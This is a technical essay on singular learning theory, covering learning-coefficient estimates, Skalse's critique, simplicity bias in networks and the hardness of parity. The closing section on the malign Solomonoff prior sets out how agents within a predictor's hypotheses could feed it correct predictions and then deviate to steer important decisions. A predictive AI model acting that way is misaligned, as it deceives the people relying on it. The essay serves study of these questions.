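The estimates for Pythia were only in the hundreds, which Urdshals and colleagues list among the serious problems with current practice. They used τ = 30, γ = 300 and runs of 100 or 200 steps, settings far from those of the linear tests. The standard formula gives τ = 30 for a data set of only about 150 examples. With a perfect sampler and a quadratic loss, these settings would put the curvature threshold γ/τ at 10, about 700,000 times the threshold in the earlier example. The estimates may therefore miss most of the directions that contribute to λ. Urdshals and colleagues compare only checkpoints of the same model under the same settings, hoping that the error affects them all alike.

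Chen and Murfet (2025) reach a similar conclusion theoretically in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*. They split the distribution of text into modes, patterns linking contexts to their continuations, and rank them by strength. They prove, under certain assumptions, that modes below a threshold hardly affect the estimate, which therefore describes a simplified version of the data. They compare the inverse temperature to a resolution dial. Their result helps explain why estimates can be stable even if training has not reached an exact minimum. It also means that a rule that matters only in rare contexts could make a program longer without changing the estimate.

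Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) ran the most detailed test at scale in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. They studied how the one-billion-weight Pythia model closes nested brackets, at all 154 public checkpoints. For each of the model's 144 components (attention heads and the processing layers between them), they varied only that component's weights. Under standard settings, SGLD moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so the draws were no longer local. When the tie to the original weights was strong enough to prevent this, it alone determined the draws.

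Ji and colleagues instead calculated the curvatures directly and added up their contributions using the formula for a quadratic loss. The total never levelled off, because the curvatures form a continuous spread with no gap between constrained and free directions. It grew about sixteenfold when they raised τ/γ from 10,000 to a million. The result is a count of the directions above a chosen threshold, and they found no threshold at which it settles on a definite λ. Within the region where predictions stayed the same, terms beyond curvature typically changed the total by only about 0.03%, so the higher-order degeneracy that distinguishes λ from a count of curved directions was almost invisible.

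Such estimates can still be useful for comparisons. Ji and colleagues found that removing components with higher estimates from the final model tended to hurt performance on the bracket task more, with a rank correlation of 0.64. But the correlation fell to 0.16 for brackets in natural text.

### Why a short code is not a short program

Even a perfect estimate of λ would give a description length only for a receiver who already has the architecture. Suppose an architecture contains a fixed table g of a million random bits and one adjustable weight w, and its output is w × g(x). The model's λ is 1/2, so with a million examples the code needs about 10 bits for the weight. A program that reproduces the output on an ordinary universal machine needs about a million bits, because it has to include the table.

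With λ = 300 and a billion examples, λ log₂ n is about 9,000 bits, or roughly one kilobyte. A language model that has memorised long passages of text can't have a complete description that short. Real architectures have short definitions, so these explain little of the gap. Either the estimate is far below the true λ, or most of the information is in the bounded remainder, which the theorem leaves unspecified.

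Changing the architecture can also alter the code length by an amount that keeps growing with the data, which changing the universal machine cannot do. For example, when the correct output is zero, switching from two 10 × 10 matrices to one raises λ by 12.5, which makes the code about 250 bits longer at a million examples and 370 bits longer at a billion.

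## Skalse's objection: does a low learning coefficient mean a simple function?

A low λ need not indicate a simple function, since changing the architecture can change λ without changing the function. Joar Skalse, who had earlier worked on why neural networks generalise, built a critique on this point in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023). He accepts Watanabe's theorems but denies that they explain why networks do well on new data.

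### The objection

A large network can fit its training data in a vast number of ways, most of which give wrong answers on other data. Skalse compares a polynomial of degree 500,000 with a network trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Each has about 500,000 parameters and is fitted to 50,000 data points. The polynomial has about 450,000 degrees of freedom left over, so we should expect it to predict badly, but the network predicts well. Degeneracy can't explain the difference, because a polynomial written with redundant parameters is degenerate too.

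The contrast is less sharp than Skalse first made it. A commenter pointed out that polynomial regression often keeps improving as one adds terms beyond the number of data points, an effect called double descent. The argument itself does not need the contrast:

1. With little data, a learner's predictions depend on its inductive bias.
2. A Bayesian learner's bias comes from its prior over parameters and from its parameter-function map, the rule that takes each parameter setting to the function it computes.
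3. The theorems of singular learning theory hold for almost any prior and any analytic map.
4. The theorems alone therefore cannot determine which functions a given architecture favours.

The theory predicts that a Bayesian learner's error on new data of the same kind falls like λ/n. Skalse calls this "a kind of Bayesian sleight of hand", because the error is low only if the architecture happens to suit the problem.

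### The polynomial example, corrected

Skalse illustrates the point with a model that has 15 parameters and can compute any polynomial of degree four or less:

f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅

The training data consist of the single point (1, 1). The functions 1, x, x², x³ and x⁴ all fit it, and 1 is intuitively the simplest. Skalse argues that x⁴ has the lowest λ, because more parameter directions leave the function unchanged at x⁴ than at the others.

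This is the second version of the example. The first used the data point (0, 0) and attached the single parameter to the constant term and the product of five parameters to x⁴. Commenters noticed that the zero function had many flat directions of its own, and that the constant function seemed to have the most freedom. Skalse then moved the data point and reversed the order of the parameters.

The corrected example still doesn't show a difference in λ. With data only at x = 1, the loss depends only on the sum of the five coefficients. Changing θ₁ always changes that sum to first order, so at every solution the loss curves in exactly one direction and λ is 1/2.

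Suppose instead that the inputs cover an interval, so that the data determine all five coefficients, and compare the true functions x⁴ and 1. Each coefficient contributes 1/2 to λ, so λ is 5/2 for both functions. A product of several parameters contributes 1/2 whether it is near zero, as with the cross w₁²w₂², or near one. The functions differ only in multiplicity, which is 11 for x⁴ and 7 for 1.

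Skalse is nevertheless right that this learner prefers x⁴ to 1. Suppose each parameter is uniform between −2 and 2, and a polynomial is close to a target if every coefficient is within 0.1 of the target's. The prior probability of landing close to x⁴ is then about 17 times that of landing close to 1, because a product of five random numbers is much more often near zero than near one. At a tolerance of 0.001, the ratio is about 120. This bias comes from volume and logarithmic factors rather than from λ.

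A smaller model makes the intended point about λ. Let f(x) = ux⁴ + v³, again with inputs over an interval.

- If the truth is x⁴, then v is near zero and the loss grows like (u − 1)² + v⁶, so λ = 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3.
- If the truth is 1, both parameters have ordinary quadratic curvature, and λ = 1.

Writing the same family as u³x⁴ + v reverses the two values. Whether the constant function has the lower λ depends on how one parameterizes the model, so inferring simplicity from λ requires knowing something about the map from parameters to functions.

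### Murfet's reply

Murfet did not dispute this, since λ measures only how much extra information it takes to refine an almost correct parameter setting within a given model. One can build a learner for which x² takes little information to refine and the zero function takes much more.

In replying to Skalse, Murfet separates two questions that people often confuse. The first is how a model with more parameters than data points can generalise at all, when classical criteria such as the Bayesian information criterion penalise every parameter. Murfet thinks singular learning theory comes close to answering this, provided that the large-sample limit is appropriate, the variance condition holds and trained networks resemble draws from the posterior. The second is why neural networks, among all singular models, generalise on the data people care about. Murfet said the theory was far from answering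 this, and that few of its results were specifically about neural networks.

What the theory offers on the second question is a reduction. If one draws a single network from the posterior after n examples, its expected loss on a new example is about

L₀ + (λ + ν)/n

where L₀ is roughly the lowest loss the model can reach, and ν, the singular fluctuation, reflects how much the fit varies across the posterior. With λ and ν both at 50, the excess after 10,000 examples is 0.01. One then has to explain why networks have low L₀, λ and ν on natural data.

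Skalse agreed with this description of the gap and accepted that the reduction was not trivial. Murfet agreed that some popular writing had led readers to think the theory had solved the second problem, and thought the theory was most promising for explaining sudden changes during training.

One of Skalse's premises needs rewording. In the discussion of *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Patrick Forré of the University of Amsterdam objected that the theory does not ignore the prior and the map, since λ depends on both. He is right, as the example ux⁴ + v³ shows. But this dependence helps only if we can calculate λ for the architecture in question, and nobody can do that for realistic networks.

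### What remains disputed

Skalse and several defenders of the theory expect low λ to go with simplicity in neural networks, but they disagree about what would explain it. One commenter described a mechanism for ReLU networks with one input, which compute a line with kinks in it. If two neighbouring pieces of the line have the same slope, the kink between them disappears, and the parameters that set its position can change without affecting the output. Functions with fewer visible kinks therefore leave more parameters free. Skalse found this plausible but answered that it is an extra fact about how networks map parameters to functions, which the general theorems do not supply. In Skalse's view, enough such facts would explain generalisation without the theorems.

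They also disagree about how much large-sample results matter. Skalse thinks classical learning theory already explains why learners generalise given unlimited data, so the interesting case is small data. For Murfet, whether the large-sample formula is useful is an empirical question. It had worked surprisingly well on small models with modest data sets, but it was not yet known how useful it would be for large language models.

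Skalse also raises an objection about smoothness, using the loss min(|x|, |y|), which is zero on both axes, like x²y². The theory leads people to expect the posterior to concentrate where the axes cross. When x and y range from −1 to 1, a central square one tenth as wide as the full square contains about 42% of the settings where x²y² is below one millionth. It contains only 10% of the settings where min(|x|, |y|) is below one millionth, because these are spread evenly along the axes. ReLU networks also have losses with corners. Smooth functions can approximate these losses closely, but the smoothing itself may create the concentration at the crossing point.

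### What random networks compute

Skalse's own explanation starts from the parameter-function map. Setting a network's weights at random produces simple functions far more often than complex ones. If training behaves roughly like picking at random among the weights that fit the data (a separate empirical claim), it will usually find a simple function.

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, tested the first step on a network small enough for counting. The network had seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units, and one binary output. Seven binary inputs have 128 combinations, so each function is a string of 128 binary outputs, and there are 2^128 possible functions, or about 3 × 10^38. The network can compute almost all of them.

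They drew up to ten billion random weight settings and counted how often each function appeared. Some functions appeared very often, whereas if all functions were equally likely, ten billion draws would almost certainly never produce the same one twice. The probabilities closely followed Zipf's law, in which the function of rank r has a probability proportional to 1/r. The fitted law gives the most common function a probability of about 1.1%. Over all 2^128 functions, the probabilities would span 39 orders of magnitude, but that is an extrapolation, because even ten billion draws cannot measure a probability far below 10^(−10).

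They measured complexity with a Lempel–Ziv measure, which is low for strings that keep repeating earlier patterns. In a sample of 100 million weight settings, every high-probability function had low complexity. Changing the distribution of the weights made little difference. The size of the smallest logical formula for a function also correlated with its probability, so the experiment doesn't show that program length in particular is the relevant measure.

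Valle Pérez and colleagues had predicted the pattern from an upper bound,

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(f) + b)

where P(f) is the probability that random weights compute f, K̃(f) is its estimated complexity, and a and b depend on the map but not on f. The reason is the same as in the two-part code for singular models: a larger volume gets a shorter code word. A function with probability P(f) needs about −log₂ P(f) bits, plus the bits that describe the architecture. A function with a 1% share needs about seven bits beyond the architecture, so a function with no short description can't have a large share.

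This bound lets us infer that a function has a short description, given the architecture, if random weights often compute it. A low λ does not support the same inference. The converse fails because a simple function may have only a tiny share of the weights. As a commenter on Skalse's post noted, the bound applies to every simple map from parameters to functions, including polynomials. It explains why no such map gives a large share to any individual complex function, but not why networks give large shares to so many of the simple functions that people find useful.

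### Varying the strength of the bias

The 2018 experiment did not show whether the bias causes good generalisation or only accompanies it. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, addressed this by varying the strength of the bias. They used the same seven inputs, but with networks of ten layers of 40 tanh units, and drew 100 million random weight settings for each case. In such networks, a larger spread of initial weights (the standard deviation σ_w) makes the output vary more erratically with the input. Raising σ_w from 1 to 8 weakened the preference for low Lempel–Ziv complexity.

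They then trained both versions on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors, and tested them on the other 64. The network with σ_w = 8 did much worse than the other on simple target functions, and both did badly on very complex ones. A learner that picked uniformly among all functions fitting the training set did no better than chance, whatever the target.

Even the weaker bias at σ_w = 8 made the simplest functions an estimated 10^25 times as likely as the average function. It failed because the number of functions grows with complexity K roughly as 2^K, so there are about 2^80 times as many functions of complexity 100 as of complexity 20. If each complex function is 2^(−80) times as likely as each simple one, the two groups have equal total probability, which is close to what Mingard and colleagues found at σ_w = 1. If each is instead 2^(−40) times as likely, the complex group is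 2^40 times as likely as the simple one, or about a trillion times. A learner can therefore be much more likely to produce any given simple function than any given complex one and still usually produce a complex one.

The paper's preprint, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023), reports a similar pattern for images. Networks with larger σ_w or more layers made more errors on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Random networks with larger σ_w also had more intricate boundaries between classes. These systems were too large for the full Bayesian calculation that was possible in the Boolean case. The preprint compares the bias to Solomonoff's prior but leaves open whether the connection is "superficial or profound".

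The right measure of complexity may vary with the architecture. Skalse expected fully connected networks to be biased towards functions with small logic circuits. Mingard (2025), in *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, proves a related result for a simplified network with discrete weights. Each such network corresponds to a logical formula made of ANDs joined by ORs, and random weights are exponentially more likely to produce functions whose shortest such formula is short. A function can have a short program and still need a very long formula of this kind.

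### Prior volume and the volume exponent

The two accounts concern different parts of the volume law V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ. The sampling experiments measure the volume at a fixed precision ε, which depends on the constant c as well as λ, while λ is only the rate at which the volume shrinks as ε decreases.

In the Boolean experiments, c does all the work. A network's 128 answers are all 0 or 1, and a small enough change to its weights usually alters none of them. Each function found by sampling therefore occupies a solid region of parameter space. As the tolerated fraction of wrong answers goes to zero, the volume settles at P(f) and stops shrinking, so the exponent is zero for every function. (An error that jumps in this way is not analytic, so Watanabe's formula doesn't apply to it.)

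The comparison between σ_w = 1 and σ_w = 8 shows that the two quantities can differ even for a smooth loss. Both bell-shaped priors are positive everywhere, so any weight setting has the same λ under either. Yet one network generalised much better. Changing the prior changed how much prior probability each region had, which λ does not measure.

The two quantities rank a pair of functions in opposite orders in the following toy example. A learner chooses one of two formulas with equal probability, then draws a weight w uniformly between −1 and 1. On outdoor pictures, where the correct output is 0, formula A outputs wx and formula B outputs 10,000w²x. On indoor pictures, which never occur in training, A outputs 0 and B outputs 1. When w = 0, the formulas give two different functions that both fit the training data perfectly.

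With the inputs scaled as in the earlier examples, the loss is w² for A and 10^8 w⁴ for B, so λ is 1/2 for A and 1/4 for B.

| Tolerance ε | Share of weights within tolerance, A | Share of weights within tolerance, B |
|---|---|---|
| 10^(−4) | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10^(−8) | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 10^(−12) | 0.0001% | 0.001% |

A has ten times the volume of B at the coarsest tolerance, although B has the lower λ. After 10,000 examples the posterior favours A by about ten to one, and the learner will probably output 0 indoors. The odds are about even after 100 million examples, and favour B by ten to one after a trillion.

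The factor of 10,000 in formula B causes the reversal. Rescaling a weight never changes λ, but it can change c by any amount. These factors multiply across the parameters of a large network, which is why *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* warns that the asymptotic formula may be exponentially far off at realistic amounts of data.

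## Parity and other functions that gradient descent fails to find

Solomonoff's predictor and the learner in Watanabe's theorems are both Bayesian. Gradient descent instead starts from one random setting of the weights and can reach only the settings that a series of small downhill steps leads to. Bayesian learning and gradient descent can give very different results on the parity problem.

### The parity problem

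Someone secretly chooses a subset of n positions. Each example is a random string of n bits, labeled by whether the number of ones at the chosen positions is odd or even. The learner must predict the labels of new strings.

The rule is simple by most measures. A program for it needs a few fixed lines plus n bits to record the subset. A network can compute it by combining the chosen bits two at a time, using a number of units proportional to n. A learner also needs few examples to identify the rule. Any two different subsets give the same label on exactly half of all strings, so each example rules out about half of the wrong subsets. For n = 30 there are about a billion subsets, and a Bayesian learner that starts with equal weights on all of them is almost certainly left with the right one after 40 examples.

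The calculation need not be long either. In *the subset parity learning problem much more than you wanted*, Dmitry Vaintrob points out that each example is a linear equation modulo 2. Gaussian elimination therefore recovers the subset from about 2n examples, in time that grows no faster than n³.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, tried gradient descent on the same problem. For n-bit inputs, their network had one hidden layer of 10n ReLU units, enough to represent every parity function. It did worse as n grew, and at around 30 bits its accuracy never rose above chance in a reasonable time.

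The learning coefficient λ does not predict this failure. For n = 30 the network has 9,601 parameters, so with a squared-error loss λ is at most about 4,800. If the large-sample formula applies at a million examples, a Bayesian learner's expected excess error at that point is at most 0.0048. On the same scale, a network that outputs zero for every string has an error of 0.5.

### Why the gradient carries almost no signal

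Suppose the labels are +1 and −1 and the loss is half the squared error.

1. The gradient for a weight wⱼ is the average of (f − y)gⱼ, where f is the network's output, y is the label, and gⱼ is the rate at which the output changes with wⱼ. The label affects this only through the average of y × gⱼ, its correlation with gⱼ.
2. Two different parity functions agree on half of all inputs, so the average of their product is zero. The 2^n parity functions are therefore like perpendicular directions of length one.
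3. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squares of gⱼ's correlations with all of them add up to at most the average of gⱼ².
4. The average squared correlation is then at most that value divided by 2^n. Adding up all the weights, the gradient varies from subset to subset with a variance of at most G²/2^n, where G² is the sum of the averages of gⱼ².

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove this bound for several losses, and it holds for every architecture. For n = 30, the part of the gradient that depends on the subset is typically no larger than G/33,000. The sampling noise in a batch of 1,000 examples is around G/32, a thousand times as large. (The subset has to be unknown. If it were known in advance, one could simply start the network at the right weights.)

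The bound limits what a single averaged gradient contains, so it does not quite prove that gradient training must fail. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) notes that the right algorithm could reconstruct the parity function from gradients on individual inputs. According to *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (2021), gradient descent with fine enough numerical precision for its batch size can simulate any efficient method that learns from examples, which would include elimination, but this requires a specially built network. When the batches are large relative to the precision, gradient descent can do no more than a statistical query algorithm, which sees only averages over the data, each with some error. Michael Kearns proved that no such algorithm learns parity functions efficiently.

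### When only a few bits count

The problem is easier if only k of the n bits affect the output and k is small. The table gives the number of possible subsets of k bits for n = 30.

| k | Possible subsets | Bits needed to single one out |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 435 | 9 |
| 3 | 4,060 | 12 |
| 4 | 27,405 | 15 |
| 8 | 5,852,925 | 22 |
| 15 | 155,117,520 | 27 |

A Bayesian learner needs roughly the number of examples in the last column, which grows like k log n. The computation gradient methods need follows the middle column. According to *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022), a statistical query algorithm needs on the order of n^k queries if each answer has a constant amount of noise. Larger batches can reduce the number of steps, but each step then takes more computation.

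Their experiments came close to this limit. They trained many kinds of network with n up to 30 and k up to 4. With the best learning rate, every kind solved the problem within 100,000 steps in at least five of 25 runs. The loss usually stayed flat for most of the run and then fell suddenly. Despite this pattern, training doesn't seem to be a random search that ends in a lucky find, because such a search would sometimes succeed early, and none of a million runs of one setup did.

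Barak and colleagues found that training makes steady progress on parity long before the loss shows it. For a single ReLU unit whose weights are all equal, the gradient for a bit in the parity differs from the gradient for a bit outside it by about n^(−(k−1)/2), where n is the number of input bits and k is the number in the parity. Telling them apart therefore takes roughly n^(k−1) examples, which for n = 30 and k = 4 is about 27,000, up to a constant factor. Training slowly amplifies this difference.

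*Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the shape of the loss explains the difficulty. It studies tree tensor networks, which extend deep linear networks from a chain of matrices to a tree of multiplications and can compute parity exactly. Among parameter settings with the smallest norm for their function, these networks have no bad local minima. They do have a very flat saddle point at a half-learned solution for the parity of n bits, where the loss can fall by no more than a constant times r^(n/2+1) at a distance r. For n = 32 and r = 0.1, that is 10^(−17) times the constant. Degeneracy lowers λ at a solution, but it can stall training at a point on the way there. The paper suggests this flatness as a possible cause of the difficulty, but does not prove that gradient descent gets stuck at the saddle point.

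### Pseudorandom functions

Parity is hard to learn with gradient methods but easy with Gaussian elimination. Pseudorandom functions, if they exist, are hard for every efficient algorithm to learn. Such a function depends on a secret key of, say, 128 random bits. Anyone with the key can compute the function quickly, but without the key no efficient test can distinguish its outputs from coin tosses. Polynomial-time training cannot learn to predict the outputs, because the trained network would be such a test.

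A Bayesian learner has no time limit. If its hypotheses include one program for each key, every one-bit output rules out about half of the remaining wrong keys, so 140 examples almost certainly leave only the right one. A large enough network can store the key in its weights, so a Bayesian learner over network parameters could identify the function too.

The existence of these functions is a standard assumption in cryptography. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) describes a theorem by Moni Naor and Omer Reingold that if it is hard to factor products of two primes that each leave remainder 3 when divided by 4, then circuits of majority gates only five layers deep can compute pseudorandom functions. In that case, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn these circuits, even if it chooses its own inputs.

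The same limit applies to any efficient approximation of Bayesian learning, including the SGLD sampler that researchers use to estimate λ. SGLD would not find the key if it started from random weights.

### Findability and the prior

In *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, a discussion with Bushnaq and Kaarel Hänni, Vaintrob concluded that what gradient descent can find matters even more than the prior, although he considers the prior well worth studying. On this view, training favors efficient, degenerate solutions only among small changes to what the network already computes. To be found, a solution needs a "learning story", a chain of steps from an ordinary starting point in which each step is easy to find and lowers the loss. Parity has no such chain, because a rule that uses all but one of the relevant bits predicts no better than chance.

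Bushnaq's slides had presented deep learning as a low-compute approximation to Solomonoff induction. He replied "I agree with this" and called the slides a simplified story. Hänni goes further and thinks Bayesian conditioning and gradient descent are typically completely different learning algorithms.

Extra information can supply the missing steps. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues gave a network several pictures of sloping lines and asked for the parity of the slopes. With enough pictures, training on the final answer alone made no progress, while training that also used the slope in each picture was much faster. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) notes that revealing one bit turns a three-bit parity problem into a two-bit one. Under a conjectured bound for ordinary networks, this lowers the number of training steps from order n² to order n, or from 900 to 30 for n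 = 30.

A language model that has learned algebra from text can also find the subset by elimination, without training on parity examples. Vaintrob expects a network that learns to solve a task indirectly like this to end up with a less efficient solution than a Bayesian learner would favour. If so, the shortest program for a task may be a poor guide to what the network computes, even when the network's answers are all correct. But Vaintrob does not claim to know how many real tasks contain parts that resemble parity.

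### Trained networks compared with Bayesian samples

On ordinary tasks, the two kinds of learner can agree surprisingly well. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez, Skalse et al. (2021) tested this. For each combination of architecture and data set, they trained between 10,000 and a million networks from different random starts until each made no training errors. They defined a network's function by its labels on a fixed test set and counted how often each function appeared. They then estimated how likely a Bayesian learner was to produce each of those functions.

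The two sets of probabilities correlated closely across several architectures, image and text data, and several variants of gradient descent. The Bayesian probabilities of functions that fit the training data varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude, and gradient descent mostly found the few most probable functions. The optimiser and batch size made smaller differences. Mingard and colleagues concluded that the bias comes mainly from the map from parameters to functions.

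But they could not sample a Bayesian network directly, so they approximated it with a Gaussian process, an approximation that is exact for infinitely wide layers. A Gaussian process is a kernel method, which predicts from similarities to the training examples. Furman and colleagues point out that kernel methods need about as much computation to evaluate a function as to learn it, so no function can be quick to evaluate but very slow to learn with these methods. The comparison could therefore hardly have revealed a gap like the one for parity.

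Later experiments drew networks at random until one fitted the training data. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) describes the conflicting results. In 2022, Chiang and colleagues found that such networks generalised about as well as trained ones. In 2024, Peleg and Hein corrected problems in the setup and found that the random networks generalised worse, in experiments with at most 32 training examples. In 2026, Yang and colleagues used larger data sets and an indirect estimate of volume, and found that typical solutions often generalised as well as trained ones.

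Pakman and colleagues suspected that the size of the data set explained the disagreement. They used networks in which every weight is +1 or −1, and estimated how many weight settings reach each test accuracy among those that fit the training data. For their basic network on handwritten digits, the results were:

| Training examples | Typical random solution | Gradient descent | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
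| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |

The gap also shrank in most of the other cases, but for a deeper network it grew from 8.3 to 12.6 points between 300 and 600 examples. Weights with only two values have no volume exponent, so these experiments test the role of prior volume and not of λ.

The answer also depends on the shape of the network. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, studied products of matrices, a common simplified model of deep networks. They proved that as the layers get wider, random solutions that fit the data become no better than networks drawn without looking at the data, even though gradient descent generalises well. As the number of layers grows, random solutions improve until they generalise perfectly. (This second proof covers only linear networks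 with a normalised prior.)

### Does λ predict grokking?

In grokking, a network fits its training data early but does badly on new data for a long time, then improves abruptly. Barak and colleagues observed this on parity when they limited the number of examples. If the general solution has a lower λ than the memorising one, grokking might be a move towards the region that a Bayesian learner prefers.

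Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, trained two-layer networks to add numbers modulo 53. Averaged over 100 runs, λ estimated from the training data alone rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on new sums climbed, while training accuracy hardly changed. But a simple measure of total curvature also peaked before the change, so λ gave little extra warning. The two measures diverged only after the network had generalised.

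Cullen and colleagues also derive formulas for λ, but these do not establish that the general solution has the lower value. With K hidden units and addition modulo p, λ is at most pK/2 for a memorising solution whose first layer stays fixed, and K(3p − 1)/2 for a typical solution with learned features. For p = 53 and K = 1,024, these values are 27,136 and 80,896, so the memorising solution has the lower value. The general solution would be sure to have the lower λ only if it effectively used fewer than about a third of its hidden units. The first formula also treats fewer weights as adjustable, so the two are not strictly comparable. The evidence that the general solution has a lower λ therefore comes from the measured curves.

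A stricter test is whether the theory predicts when the change happens. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, trained 500 networks on the same kind of addition, and 168 of them grokked. He compared the time each one took with its change in free energy. The trend was in the direction he expected but explained little of the variation. In a second test on small networks that pass through several sudden changes, the direction of the trend depended on how he detected the changes.

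The weak result is not surprising, because in the chemical theory that inspired the test, the speed of a reaction depends on the height of the barrier between two states, which the difference between their energies does not determine. Lakkapragada leaves measuring such barriers to future work. He also mentions a case in which a large network that memorised had a lower estimated λ than a compact one that generalised, although the two had different architectures.

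### What λ licenses about a trained network

Vaintrob considers it reasonable to treat gradient descent and Bayesian learning alike within the region around one solution, so a reliable estimate of λ can support conclusions about small changes to a trained network's weights. But a low estimate does not show that training reached the region because its λ is low. Cullen and colleagues make the same distinction, saying that λ determines how competing regions rank, while the dynamics of training determine whether and when a network moves between them.

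Even if a solution with a low λ provably exists, we need evidence that gradient descent can reach it from a realistic starting point before we can infer that a trained network will contain it. Training may also reach a solution with a high λ first and stop there.

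## The argument that the Solomonoff prior is malign

The best-known alignment argument based on program length concludes that the Solomonoff prior is malign, meaning that much of its weight goes to programs containing agents who predict well in order to influence whoever reads the predictions. The argument concerns an ideal Bayesian learner, which, unlike gradient descent, has no trouble finding a hypothesis. Paul Christiano made the argument in a 2016 blog post, *What does the universal prior actually look like?*, and Xu (2020) restated it in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*.

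### The premises

Suppose that people feed a camera's data to a Solomonoff predictor and base an important decision on its predictions. The intended hypothesis is a program that simulates our universe and reads off the camera's data. According to the argument, a different kind of program may receive more weight.

1. Some short programs simulate whole universes in which intelligent agents evolve. The prior charges for a program's length but not for its running time, so evolution can take as long as it needs.
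2. These agents can discover that their universe has simple laws, and that a short program might therefore be reading bits from some part of it. They can guess which parts such a program would read.
3. Some of the agents want to influence other universes, and can do so wherever someone relies on the prior.
4. They can work out where people use the prior for important decisions, and what data those people have fed it. They then write the same data into the parts of their own universe that a short program is likely to read.
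5. They continue the data correctly until a decision matters, then deviate in whatever direction serves their goals.
6. The programs that read these messages have more total weight than the honest hypothesis.

Both kinds of program fit the data equally well until the agents deviate, so the data up to that point don't change the prior odds between them. If the prior gave the agents' programs more weight, the predictor follows those programs when the agents deviate.

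Xu argues that a program can predict correctly a million times and then make a false prediction without containing an instruction to switch. The program specifies only the laws of a universe, a starting state and a place to read from. The plan to deceive develops inside the simulation, so it adds nothing to the program's length. This answers the objection that the switch would need its own instruction, making the program longer than one that always predicts correctly.

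### Where the agents save bits

A description of our universe that goes through another universe could, surprisingly, be shorter than a direct one. Xu compares this to a programming language in which one must type every character ten times, except inside quotation marks. The shortest way to write almost any program in that language is to put ordinary code in quotation marks and add a command to run it. Going through another universe likewise adds a fixed length to the description but shortens everything after it.

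Specifying the location of the data takes up most of the honest hypothesis's length. The laws of our universe may be short, but the program must also pick out one planet, one camera and one starting time, and specify how to turn the state of a storage device into bits. The prior does not favor places where someone is running a predictor, so a program that reads bits from the inside of a star is an equally legitimate hypothesis.

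The agents, by contrast, care only about data streams that affect important decisions, so they can spread their effort over those and ignore the insides of stars. Participants in the debate call this advantage the "anthropic update". The agents can also make their messages easy to find, for example by repeating them in many places, whereas nobody designed the camera to be easy for a short program to read.

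As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the streams that matter make up only 2^(−100) of the total weight of all streams that honest programs read. By ignoring the rest, the agents save 100 bits in singling out our camera.

| Part of the description | Honest hypothesis | Agents' hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Laws and starting state of our universe | 200 | – |
| Where the camera's data are, and how to read them | 300 | – |
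| A simple universe in which agents evolve | – | 40 |
| A place to read from that the agents have guessed correctly | – | 25 |
| The agents' decision to attempt this | – | 15 |
| Our camera's stream, out of all streams that matter | – | 400 |
| Total | 500 bits | 480 bits |

The agents' hypothesis is 20 bits shorter, so it starts with about a million times the weight. The second column has no separate entry for the laws of our universe because the agents find them by searching, and the 400 bits cover the choice of both universe and camera. The result depends on whether the agents' saving, here 100 bits, exceeds their overhead, here 80 bits. If the streams that matter made up 2^(−60) of the weight, the agents would save only 60 bits, and the honest hypothesis would have about a million times the weight of theirs.

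Nobody knows the actual numbers. Christiano thought it plausible that, ignoring programs that do nothing interesting, the agents have more than a millionth or a billionth of the prior's weight, which is an overhead of 20 to 30 bits. Xu used Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by a fixed rule, and guessed 6 bytes for the rule, 8 for a starting pattern and 2 for the place to read, or 128 bits in total. In the example, the agents would win by at least 70 bits with Christiano's figure and lose by 28 with Xu's.

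Xu nevertheless expects the agents to win, because singling out an important decision made with this prior might take a million bytes of information. But a megabyte of observations may have a much shorter description, so this figure is a poor guide to the saving. Xu separately guesses that one universe in a million to a billion uses a universal machine that favours the agents, and that one decision in a thousand is important, which together save only 30 to 40 bits.

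### Cohen's objections

Michael Cohen, who works on the theory of ideal agents, doubts that the agents could control what the program outputs. In *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* (2021), he considers a Turing machine that computes the agents' universe on its work tapes and writes its predictions on a separate output tape. Nothing on the work tapes depends on the output tape, so the agents can never observe what the machine writes. For every machine that writes a 1 in some situation, there is an equally simple machine that writes a 0 in the same situation. If the machine has 80 output instructions with three equally likely options each, the agents face 3^80 possibilities, or about 127 bits of uncertainty.

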